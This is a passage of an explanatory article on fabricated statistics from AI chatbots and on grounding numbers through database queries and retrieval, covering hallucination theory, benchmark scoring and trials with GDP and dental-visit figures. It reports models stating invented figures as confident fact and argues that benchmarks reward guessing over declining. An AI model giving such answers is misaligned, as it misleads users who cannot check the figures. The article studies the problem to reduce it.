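# Grounding Numeric Claims in Structured Databases to Limit Fabricated Statistics

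## Invented statistics and three ways to answer a numeric question

Grounding numeric claims in structured databases is a method for keeping AI chatbots from making up statistics. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini, write fluently on almost any subject and often include figures such as growth rates, case counts, and percentages. Some of these figures are wrong, and readers can rarely tell which. Grounding means tying a claim to an outside source that people can consult. A structured database suits numbers well because it stores each one under named fields, so software can look up the value for a given place and year without searching for a sentence that mentions it.

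Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) points out that a user who asks for a growth rate wants the number an official agency has published. A reasonable approximation is no substitute, whereas an essay draft with a few mistakes is still usable because its author can revise it.

### How a language model writes a number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. Software then picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. Numbers are generated the same way as words. Some models split a number into single digits, and others split it into chunks of up to three digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gives the example of 2718281.828459045, which is split into 271, 828, 1, a decimal point, 828, 459 and 045. The chunks before the decimal point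 do not line up with the thousands and the millions.

Models learn their probabilities in training by predicting the next token across a vast body of text. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, note that the usual training penalty treats number tokens as unrelated categories. If the next token is 66, the penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to 66, regardless of whether the rest went to 67 or to 12.

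The digits are still far from random. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) found that a model's internal state largely encodes a number's order of magnitude before the first digit appears, even though that magnitude depends on where the digits stop and where the decimal point falls, which the model writes late. They studied models continuing a series of numbers rather than recalling a statistic, so the parallel is only suggestive, but it fits the common experience that invented figures are about the right size.

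The model never looks the number up in this process. The most probable digits may well be correct if the training text repeated the statistic many times, but the model can still produce digits if the text never contained it. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, argue that a model can gain numerical competence, the ability to compute correctly, while losing numerical discipline, the tendency to refrain from stating quantities for which the input gives no basis.

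### Kinds of wrong number

A model's false statements are usually called "hallucinations". Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence. That definition is too broad here because it covers both outdated population figures and invented ones. In this section, a fabricated statistic is a number that a model states as fact but that no source or calculation supports. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) makes a similar distinction, listing made-up numerical data separately from answers that get the main idea right but the details wrong.

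Plenty of wrong numbers do have a source. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union compiled from errors that journalists found in chatbot answers, has good specimens:

- Outdated: Microsoft's Copilot gave NATO 30 members, citing a 2023 article. Sweden's entry in 2024 had brought the total to 32.
- Misattributed: ChatGPT reported seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe". Seven was the count for the UK alone.
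- Stripped of context: ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events. Only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge, so the share among events that anyone could assess was about 86%, where the sentence suggests 11%.

A number can also be attached to the wrong source, which *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) classifies as a referential error. A number can also be misdefined. For example, *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes memos that use operating cash flow and free cash flow interchangeably, although companies disclose both and they measure different things.

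The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Fresher data corrects an outdated figure but not a misdefined one. However, it can be very hard to tell from the outside which kind of error has occurred. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a talk from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes a chatbot that answered a question about government debt with 117.1. The IMF's own publication had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The model may have invented 117.1, or the figure may have come from an earlier edition or from another agency that defines debt differently. Strictly, calling a number fabricated means claiming that no source contains it, but in practice people settle for a reasonable search that finds nothing.

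### Why an invented number is hard to spot

Suppose someone in Connecticut asks a chatbot, "What share of adults in this state saw a dentist last year?", and it answers 68.4%. Hardly anyone knows dental statistics from memory, so the reader is unlikely to notice if the figure is wrong. It also looks plausible. State values for 2024 ranged from 58.1% in Texas to 75.2% in Connecticut, according to the data site America's Health Rankings, and health agencies publish such figures to one decimal place. In *StatGPT*, an IMF paper, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) call chatbot figures of this sort "dangerously 'reasonable'".

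Readers can't spot a wrong figure from the wording either, because the same confident sentence could contain 68.4 or 75.2. The Market Research Society, a British trade body, expects inexperienced users to take good vocabulary and grammar as signs of a correct answer, and to eventually ignore the standard disclaimers. Tebrake says this is his biggest fear about these tools.

Some invented quantities are harder to catch than others. In their work on summaries of financial documents, Li and Liu place currency amounts such as "USD 1.3 billion" among the easiest, since a simple pattern search finds them. A phrase like "growth of 11%" has to be compared with the source. A claim such as "maintained stable debt levels" is the hardest to catch, because it is quantitative but contains no digits. Readers of a summary can check it against the document it came from, while readers of a chatbot answer that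 gives no source have to find the document first.

They also have to find the right series. A statistical series is one defined measure for one population over time, such as annual real GDP growth for Italy, and a plain question usually matches several. For a request as simple as growth and inflation in the G7 countries, Tebrake's slides list twenty possible providers and eleven candidate measures. Luo and colleagues count a figure for or against a claim only when company, reporting period, metric definition, accounting basis, scope, units and source version all match, and few readers will check all that for a number that looks fine.

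### The dentist question and its data

The dentist question has more than one answer. The main source for US states is the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a survey the states run with the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Respondents say how long ago they last "visited a dentist or a dental clinic for any reason". The North Carolina State Center for Health Statistics' *2024 BRFSS Survey Results* reports that 66.1% of the state's adults had gone within the past 12 months (95% confidence interval: 64.3% to 67.8%). The share was 57.5% in the western part of the state.

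The National Center for Health Statistics (2024) drew on a second federal survey for a release about older adults. That survey asks about the last "dental examination or cleaning", so a person who went only to have a tooth pulled would count in the BRFSS but arguably not in this survey.

"Last year" causes trouble too. Someone who told an interviewer in March 2024 about a visit in the past 12 months may have gone in 2023. For some years, the survey has no value at all. BenefitsPRO's *Top 5 states for recent dental visits* (2024) reported in October 2024 that the CDC's newly posted 2023 data contained no dental results, because the survey had last asked the question in 2022. A person asking about "last year" in 2024 should have been told that this survey had no figure for 2023 and that the nearest was for 2022. Declining to answer, or saying that the data cannot settle the question, is called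 abstention.

KFF's *Adults Who Report Visiting the Dentist or Dental Clinic*, from a US health policy organisation, provides the survey's results as a table. Here are three of its lines, with the year moved into a column:

| state | year | all_adults | male | female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 2024 | 0.6470 | 0.6253 | 0.6669 |
| Alaska | 2024 | 0.6553 | 0.6003 | 0.7164 |
| Connecticut | 2024 | 0.7519 | 0.7303 | 0.7723 |

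Each row in a table is a record of the same kind, here one state in one year, and each column holds one kind of information about those records. A database usually contains many tables, and its schema describes those tables, their columns and the links between them. The schema might specify that `all_adults` is a fraction between 0 and 1, and that a separate table of populations shares the `state` column. A structured store holds data in tables or in a graph with named fields, and a formal query can search and compute over that data.

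SQL is the standard language for querying tables. If the table above has the name `dental_visits`, this line of SQL returns 0.7519:

`SELECT all_adults FROM dental_visits WHERE state = 'Connecticut' AND year = 2024`

A language model cannot run the line itself, so it makes a tool call, which is a request to outside software that returns a result to the model. A number's provenance is the record of which source, data and computation produced it. For 0.7519, that would be KFF's table, the 2024 survey behind it, and the query.

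### Three routes to an answer

In free generation, the model receives only the question and writes a sentence containing a number. The number may be correct, or it may be the value for an earlier year, a national figure instead of a local one, or digits that merely fit the sentence. Readers cannot trace the number to a source, and asking for a citation does not solve this, because the model generates the citation the same way it generates the number.

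In text retrieval, software searches for passages or web pages that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the question. The model answers from them, often with links, so the possible errors depend on the pages. The BenefitsPRO article about the missing 2023 data also mentions a Delta Dental survey of about 1,000 people, in which 83% of the participants with health insurance had seen a dentist in 2023. That sentence matches the words "saw a dentist last year" better than anything from the CDC, but it describes the wrong population. The release on older adults has a table whose "Total" row gives 63.7%. Without its heading, the row could be mistaken for a figure for all adults, when it covers people aged 65 and over in 2022. In *Knowing When to Ask*, a Google paper on linking models to public data, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) say that statistical data is particularly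 difficult for retrieval because it comes in many formats and often needs a good deal of background to interpret.

The third route is the structured query. The model receives the question with a schema or other guide to the data, writes a query, and sends it in a tool call. The database returns a value, and the model puts it into a sentence. Tebrake and colleagues build their IMF system this way so that the model never has to generate the statistic. In a talk, Tebrake promises "no hallucinations", which holds for the value the database returns but is too strong for the answer as a whole. The query can name the wrong column or year, or miss something the question leaves unsaid. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite the question "Is California the biggest economy in the World?", which calls for comparing a state with countries. The model also writes the final sentence token by token, and Solatorio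 (2025) warns in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank proposal for checking numbers before they reach the screen, that models may alter even values they have correctly retrieved.

Still, readers can inspect a faulty query. Anyone who can read SQL will notice a wrong filter such as `year = 2022`, but a number recalled from memory comes with no query to check. Being able to check the query may or may not lead to calibrated trust, meaning that people accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

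Real systems often combine the routes. One of the two designs in *Knowing When to Ask* fetches tables from a structured store and then has the model read them as text.

### What a correct answer needs

An answer can have the wrong series, value, computation or wording even when the other three are correct. *Fin-RATE* (2026), which tests models on US company filings, has error categories that correspond fairly closely to these: the wrong metric, the wrong period, the wrong formula applied to correct inputs, and the wrong units or scale.

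Choosing the series means specifying the measure, the population, the period and the source. Solatorio writes a numeric claim as a record with fields for indicator, entity, time, value and unit, plus details such as the dataset version. Even this much detail may not be enough to identify a single figure. KFF and America's Health Rankings use the same survey, year and definition, and both report 75.2% for Connecticut. But for the United States, KFF reports 66.2% and America's Health Rankings reports 67.5%, presumably because they combine the states differently.

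The value is the number in the chosen series. In Solatorio's example of a failure, a model puts Philippine growth in 2024 at 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. Models sometimes make such mistakes even when they cite the right dataset.

Computation is necessary when nobody has published the number in the form needed. With survey data, simple division can give the wrong percentage even when both counts are correct. In western North Carolina, 472 of 735 respondents had seen a dentist within the year, which is 64.2%. The published share is 57.5%, because the statisticians weight the responses to make the sample resemble the population.

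Wording is the easiest of the four to overlook. A careless conversion turns the fraction 0.7519 into 0.75% instead of 75.2%. "About 6%" is a fair way to report Philippine growth of 5.7%, but "6.0%" is false. For Connecticut, the careful wording is that 75.2% of adults surveyed in 2024 had visited a dentist in the previous 12 months, which is not quite what the person asked.

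## Answering from the model's memory

A chatbot that looks nothing up can answer only from what it learned in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The paper also proves that ordinary training leads to errors of this kind even if every training document is true. The proof matters here because most published statistics, like an obscure person's birthday, appear rarely in training data.

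### Why true training text still produces errors

The proof concerns base models, which have gone through pretraining on next-token prediction but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues sort all plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E. The model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to E.

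They then use the same model for an easier job, telling valid statements from errors. Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. An inequality links the two jobs:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

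The classifier can pass an error or reject a valid statement. If it passes an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the probabilities of all such errors add up to at least the fraction of E that passes. If it rejects a valid statement, the model gave that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. Such statements make up some share of the training text, and a model that matches the text overall must put about the same share of its probability on statements at or below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest falls on errors. Adding the error probabilities from the two cases gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

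The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes this gap small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the training penalty. Later training can widen the gap. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

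### Facts that appear once

How often the classification fails depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays don't, and knowing ten thousand of them is no help with the next one. For arbitrary facts like these, where each question has one right answer that chance might as well have picked, the paper has a more specific result. It uses the singleton rate, which is the fraction of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. With at least 99% probability,

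error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 0.20. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 0.005, and the third is 0.015. Subtracting both from the singleton rate gives 0.18, so a perfectly calibrated base model will get at least 18% of its birthday answers wrong. The paper's upper bound for the best method is about 20% here, so the estimate is tight. The lower bound needs a lot of data, though. With one million statements it drops to about 8%, and with ten thousand it is useless because it falls below zero.

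The singleton rate estimates how much the model has never read, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. It does not imply that models forget whatever they have read only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in a very large sample appeared only once, about a fifth of future questions will concern people who never appeared in it. A model that imitates its training text will give a date for those people too.

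The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that the facts have no pattern, which is the assumption that matters most for statistics. Connecticut's dental visit rate does follow a pattern, since it resembles the previous year's rate and those of similar states. This narrows the possible answers but doesn't identify the right one. The state values for 2024 ranged from 58.1% to 75.2%, which leaves 172 possible answers at one decimal place. A model that has learned this range will produce believable figures, but they will usually be wrong.

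Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to a popular claim. A system that answered from a database of questions and answers, used a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. However, it would do poorly at imitating human text, which is what pretraining trains models to do.

### Why most statistics are rare facts

Thousands of articles repeat the US unemployment rate every month, but the share of adults in western North Carolina who had seen a dentist, 57.5%, appears in a state report and probably almost nowhere else. One survey question, asked in 50 states for ten years and broken down by sex, yields 1,000 values, of which journalists will quote perhaps a few dozen. Breaking the results down by county and age group multiplies that number, and each new year adds values that older text cannot contain.

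*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) tested recall of 18 indicators for 177 countries, or 3,186 cells. All four models gave figures for each country's total AI training compute and total model parameters, and virtually all of these fell outside the verified range. The models did far better on whether a country had published a national AI strategy, as expected for a yes/no question, where a guess has a fair chance of being right. The compute figures are an extreme case because few countries have a well-known value for a model to learn. Accuracy for a country depended more on the indicator and its true value than on a general divide between the Global North and South.

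### Why later training does not stop the guessing

A base model imitates text, and developers then train it further to be helpful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this training, rather than say "I don't know", because of how benchmarks score answers. The usual rule gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is only 10% sure of a figure can expect 0.1 points from guessing and zero from declining, so even an unlikely guess has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

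"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, a right one would earn one, and declining would score zero. Guessing then has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. The paper recommends adding this rule to the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little effect while dozens of other benchmarks reward guessing. The arithmetic is hard to dispute. It is less certain that scoring is the main reason assistants still guess, since the paper argues from incentives and does not compare models trained under both rules.

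*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that does penalise guessing. It tests recall of difficult facts from several fields. Its main score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining counts as zero. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results in November, and the best models scored only slightly above 0. In the company's 2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46, though Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

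The scores give a rough estimate of how often the models decline to answer. Fable's 68% right and score of 46 imply that it got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Gemini was right on at most 68% of questions, so it was wrong on at most 14% and declined or only partly answered at least 18%. That is a big improvement in a year, and it comes from declining more often as well as from answering more questions correctly. The questions are not specifically about statistics, however, so these percentages don't carry over to questions about growth rates or dental visits.

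### Two trials with growth figures

The best-known test with official statistics comes from the IMF. Tebrake and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same prompt 25 times, asking for a table of growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025 using the latest *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular forecasting report. According to Conversable Economist, ChatGPT was correct 34% of the time when they entered the prompt ten times in one conversation, and 17% when they entered it in ten separate conversations. The other five times, they loaded the report itself, and ChatGPT was correct 14% of the time.

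These percentages must be shares of units smaller than whole tables, most likely the 56 individual cells in each, because ten tables can only give multiples of 10% and five can only give multiples of 20%. A user who needed the whole table to be correct would therefore have fared even worse than 34% suggests.

The test also measures memory less directly than it appears to. The description on Conversable Economist does not specify which version of ChatGPT was used or whether it could search the web. In the last condition, the correct figures were in the conversation, so the 14% reflects trouble with reading a long document. The IMF also revises its figures between editions, so a model that accurately recalled last year's edition would lose points. The gap between 34% and 17% may mean little, because ten answers in one conversation are not independent, and a good first table can be copied in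 the other nine.

In the IMF's debt example, the chatbot's figure of 117.1 was about 5% below the published gross debt and 20% above the net debt, so it would look reasonable to someone who expected either measure. Tebrake uses the example to argue for StatGPT, the IMF's query-writing system.

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) includes a cleaner test of memory. It asked a range of tools for the UK's quarterly GDP changes in 1973, a period chosen on the assumption that few websites would have the data. One tool, Meta's open model Llama 3.1, ran on a local computer with no web access and was asked the same question four times in one session. The first row below shows the official figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

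| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Llama 3.1, first run | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1, second run | −1.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | −0.9% |
| Llama 3.1, third run | −0.8% | 0.4% | −1.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1, fourth run | −0.7% | 0.5% | −1.9% | 2.8% |

Every row looks like a plausible year of GDP data. But Llama's figure for the first quarter was far from the actual growth rate, an exceptional 4.9%. A model that fills gaps with typical values will be least accurate for unusual periods, which are often the ones people ask about.

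A small DeepSeek model, also offline, wrote out its reasoning before it answered. It guessed that the economy had grown by 5% or 6% over the year, then tried quarterly figures with phrases like "Let's say it increased by 2%". Its final answer was 4%, 3%, 5% and −2%, which it clearly labelled as hypothetical, and it advised consulting the ONS. That is a much better answer than Llama's, even though the numbers are no more accurate.

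The tools with web access had mixed results. Google's Gemini was right, and Microsoft's Copilot was right on its second attempt. ChatGPT was off by 0.1 points for the first two quarters because it had found an old ONS page, and it declined to answer when the authors tried again on another day. Claude and DuckDuckGo's search assistant also declined. In Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Jaan Nellis, one of the two authors, attributes the errors mainly to searches that picked out-of-date pages. The trial is therefore mostly about retrieval, and it used only one question, put to the tools available in June 2025.

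### Number errors in conversations and summaries

Neither trial shows how often ordinary users receive wrong numbers. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) come closer in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. They checked 800 real exchanges by hand and found hallucinations in 31.4% overall and in 60% of those on "Math & Number Problems". The 60% figure is not a rate of invented statistics, because the category includes arithmetic puzzles, such as finding the price of a bat from the combined price of a bat and a ball. The category is probably also small, since the 400 conversations fall into 24 topics, an average of about 17 each. Ren and colleagues also count answers that miss the point of the question as hallucinations. Only 157 of the 800 exchanges, about 20%, contradicted known facts. The conversations date from April to August 2023, so the models are several generations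 old.

A model can also insert remembered numbers when it has been given a text to work from. Li and Liu fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, by training it further on about 1,000 samples of financial writing. They then had the original and fine-tuned models summarise 240 financial texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in a summary of those texts had to be invented. The original model included one in 0.8% of these summaries and the fine-tuned model in 96.7%. Across all 240 texts, 37% of the fine-tuned model's summaries contained the figure "USD 3.3 billion", whichever company the text was about. The model had apparently learned that a financial summary includes a sum of money, and it supplied one from memory.

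Li and Liu also conclude that teaching a model to calculate makes this worse, but their own breakdown undercuts the claim. When they added financial questions and arithmetic to the training, the overall rate of invented currency amounts rose from 82.5% to 90.8%. For texts without amounts, however, the rate fell from 96.7% to 90.0%. The whole increase came from texts that did contain amounts, where the automatic detector is less reliable. Li and Liu acknowledge that it flagged figures the original model had copied correctly. The main result holds despite this problem, but it describes one small model after short, narrow training, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

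### Where memory is good enough

Some statistics are safe to ask a model for. For *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve Board working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly US economic data going back to the 1940s, without giving it web search or other tools. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, measured as root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

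| Decade | Unemployment | Consumer price inflation | Real GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

An error of 0.07 points is impressive for unemployment, which newspapers report to one decimal place. The model dates from mid-2024, and newer ones may well do better.

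A statistic's stability seems to matter as much as its fame, because GDP growth is about as famous as unemployment, yet the model recalled it less accurately. Unemployment usually changes little from one quarter to the next, so a model that recalls the period only roughly will be nearly right. GDP growth varies more, and the model reproduced the booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings. The definitions exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The inflation series covers the past four quarters, which smooths it, while the growth series take one quarter's change and scale it up to an annual rate. The larger errors in early decades may reflect both the smaller amount of online text about them and a more volatile economy.

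Revisions cause a subtler error. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP and correct it later, and the news mostly covers the first estimate. When Crane and colleagues asked the model for the revised figures, its answers behaved like a weighted average, with about 59% of the weight on the revised figure and 41% on the first estimate. The model can therefore give a number that no agency published, even though both real figures were in its training data.

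A user who asks only once should also expect somewhat worse results than the table suggests, because the table averages ten answers, which removes some of the noise. Individual GDP answers for the same quarter varied with a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points. The instructions also required an answer every time, so the study didn't test whether the model would have declined when its memory was poor. For most of the series, errors roughly doubled over the year before the model's training data ended in April 2024, probably because less had been written about those months by then. When asked about quarters up to 2027, the model also gave figures, as forecasts.

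## Answering from retrieved text

A model can correctly report a statistic that wasn't in its training data if text retrieval supplies the right page. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and ChatGPT and Gemini use it whenever they search the web before answering.

In *T²-RAGBench*, Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025) tested answering from retrieved text on 23,088 questions whose numeric answers are in 7,318 documents from company filings and annual reports, which mix text with tables. The models could not answer the questions from memory. They got 72–79% right when given the correct document, but at most 41% when software had to find it first, according to a summary by Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026) in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*. Retrieval therefore helps a great deal, but accuracy is still more than 30 points lower than when the models are given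 the correct document.

### Splitting documents

Long reports are awkward to search as a whole, so software usually cuts them into passages of a few hundred tokens. A paragraph of prose mostly still makes sense on its own, but part of a table may not. Suppose the software cuts KFF's table of dental visits somewhere above Connecticut. The second passage would then contain this line:

`Connecticut | 2024 | 0.7519 | 0.7303 | 0.7723`

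The first passage contains the headings for all adults, men and women, and the title that explains what the fractions measure. A model that receives only the second passage has to guess which of the three fractions is the overall figure. The "Total" row in the federal release on older adults is likewise misleading without its heading.

Software can keep each table in one piece or repeat the headings in every passage. Another remedy, contextual retrieval, has a language model write a short summary of each document, with the company, the reporting period and the main measures, and attaches it before indexing. Akarsu and colleagues found that this raised the share of questions for which the right document appeared in the top five results by 2 to 3 percentage points. Their main experiments indexed every document whole, so the gain might be larger for documents that software has split. The documents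 average about 920 tokens, closer to a page than to a full annual report, so the benchmark largely avoids the problem of splitting. If the model writes the wrong year in a summary, the error can distort every later search that uses it.

### Comparing meanings

Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The one Akarsu and colleagues used, from OpenAI, produces 3,072 numbers per text. The software converts the question in the same way and compares the two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

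similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. Texts about the same thing should have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, which gives a value close to 1. This works well for paraphrases, so a question about who "saw a dentist" can match a passage about people who "visited a dental clinic".

Retrieval works less well for numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) give the example of two sentences, one saying that a company's market share grew by 2% and the other that it grew by 20%. The sentences have the same topic and almost the same words, but an investor would read them very differently. They tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that the models generally struggled to capture such numerical details.

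This matters less for the number in the answer. People who ask for a growth rate don't know it yet, so the search rarely has to tell 2% from 20%. But questions also contain other numbers, mainly years, ages and thresholds, and a search that can't tell those apart will return the wrong passage.

Statistical agencies report the same measure for every place and year in nearly identical wording, so many of their passages differ in little more than the place and year. Revised editions add more near-duplicates, like the old page that misled ChatGPT in the Market Research Society's trial.

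Strich and colleagues built their benchmark from existing questions that assumed the reader already had the document open. The right answer to a question about "year-over-year revenue growth", for example, depends on the company and the year. Financial experts who checked a sample judged that only 11.8% of the original questions had a single right answer without the document. The researchers then had a language model add details such as the company's name, its sector and the year of the report, and the share rose to 93%. Akarsu and colleagues cite lower figures for this check, 7.3% before and 83.9% after. If those are right, about one question in six is still ambiguous, and some of the apparent search failures are faults in the benchmark. But few real users specify a company, sector and report year, so in that respect the benchmark makes searching easier than it usually is.

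### Ranking the candidates

Keyword search is much older than embeddings and takes no account of meaning. BM25, the standard method, scores a document by the words it shares with the question. Repeating a word helps less each time, and long documents get a penalty. Because a company name or a fiscal year either appears in a document or doesn't, this crude approach suits financial questions. In the tests by Akarsu and colleagues, it beat embeddings:

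| Search method | Right document ranked first | Right document in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 24.8% | 58.7% |
| Embeddings, searching with an invented answer | 22.1% | 54.4% |
| Keywords (BM25) | 29.3% | 64.4% |
| Keywords and embeddings combined | 30.8% | 69.5% |
| Combined, with grading and rewriting | 30.2% | 65.8% |
| Combined, with summaries attached | 32.7% | 71.7% |
| Combined, with reranking | 47.2% | 81.6% |

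The combined method gives each document a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each of the two lists and adds the scores. A document that comes third in both lists gets 2/63, or about 0.0317, slightly more than the 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.0307, for a document that comes first in one list and tenth in the other. The method therefore favours documents that rank fairly high in both searches.

Reranking brought by far the largest gain. A second model processes the question together with each of the 50 best candidates, which would be too slow for the whole collection. Because it processes both texts together, it is more likely to detect that a passage is about the wrong year. But even with reranking, the top result was the wrong document more than half the time.

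Two attempts to use a language model in the search did worse than simpler methods. In the first, GPT-4.1-mini made up an answer to each question, and the software looked for documents that resembled it, on the theory that even an invented answer looks more like the target passage than a question does. Akarsu and colleagues blame the poor result on invented figures that pulled the search towards the wrong documents. That may be part of it, but if embeddings barely register figures, as Deng and colleagues found, other invented details could have misled the search as much.

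In the second, GPT-4.1-mini graded the top five documents from the combined search. If none was clearly relevant, the system rewrote the question and searched again, which happened for 63% of the questions. Akarsu and colleagues take this as a sign that the first search often returned poor results, but the combined search had missed the right document for only about 30% of the questions. For roughly another third, the right document was among the five and the grader didn't mark it as clearly relevant, which makes the grader a weak safeguard against answering from the wrong document.

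### Reading and calculating

Finally, the model reads the top passages, typically three to five, and writes the answer. Financial tables often put several years side by side and give the unit once, at the top, so the model can easily copy the figure for a neighbouring year or report thousands as millions. Finding the right document doesn't prevent these errors. In the IMF's trial, ChatGPT did poorly even with the report loaded.

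It is hard to say how often models misread a page. In tests by Akarsu and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini answered 35.0% of questions correctly when given the correct document, about half of what Strich and colleagues had found with other models on the same benchmark. A gap that large probably comes from differences in the prompts or in how the software extracted the answers, so scores from the two papers shouldn't be compared. Comparisons within Akarsu and colleagues' newer paper are safer. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell to 28.2% with documents from the combined search and 25.1% with documents from keyword search. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, scored 6 to 7 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini when both read the same search results.

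Both papers also use a lenient scoring rule. If a* is the model's number and a is the correct one, both taken without their signs, the rule computes

q = (a*/a) × 10^(−round(log₁₀(a*/a)))

and accepts the answer if q is within 0.01 of 1. In effect, it allows an error of about 1% and ignores any factor of ten. There is a reason for this, because reports switch between thousands and millions and between fractions and percentages. But the rule would accept 0.75% for Connecticut's 75.2%, since 0.75/75.2 is about 0.00997 and multiplying by 100 gives a q of 0.997. It would also accept a 4% rise in place of a 4% fall. Some answers that pass would badly mislead a reader.

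Many questions also need a calculation, such as a growth rate from two years' revenue. *Trusting your LLM*, an evaluation by the US policy research organisation Mathematica, found that models made substantial errors when they had to reason without running code. These errors were often large enough to change a decision maker's conclusions. Accuracy improved greatly when the models could access the data and run code. Under those conditions, ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal inference task right, but not every population estimate.

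Code can't help if the search never found the inputs. *Developing AI Assistants to Improve Access to Education Information*, from the American Institutes for Research (AIR), lists seemingly simple questions that people ask about schools, such as which school districts had the largest fall in maths scores in 2024. Unless somebody has already written that up, no passage contains the answer, and working it out requires two years of scores for every district in the country. A search that returns five passages will cover only a handful of districts. The model can compare those and name the worst, and its answer will look as complete as one based on every district. The same problem affects national totals, averages and questions that begin with "how many".

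### General and specific questions

The benchmarks use a fixed collection that contains every answer, whereas the open web may not contain the answer to a given question. Erika Tyagi, Kristin Blagg and Emily Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a US think tank, assess how reliably AI answers data questions. They describe tools like ChatGPT as a new "front door" to information.

Such a tool probably answers broad questions better than specific ones. Many reports and news articles quote national figures, so a search is likely to find a correct one. The figure for a single college may exist only in a data file that people have to download or filter, and web search is much better at finding pages than rows in a file. The closest match is then a report about colleges in general, which may be a few years old or define enrolment differently from the dataset. A reader who follows the link will see a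 respectable publication and have little reason to doubt the answer.

When users ask the model for code to analyse a dataset, it can also get the variable names or missing-value codes wrong, and these must match the dataset exactly. Code that runs but selects the wrong rows is worse than code that crashes, because the user may not notice the error.

### A website of invented statistics

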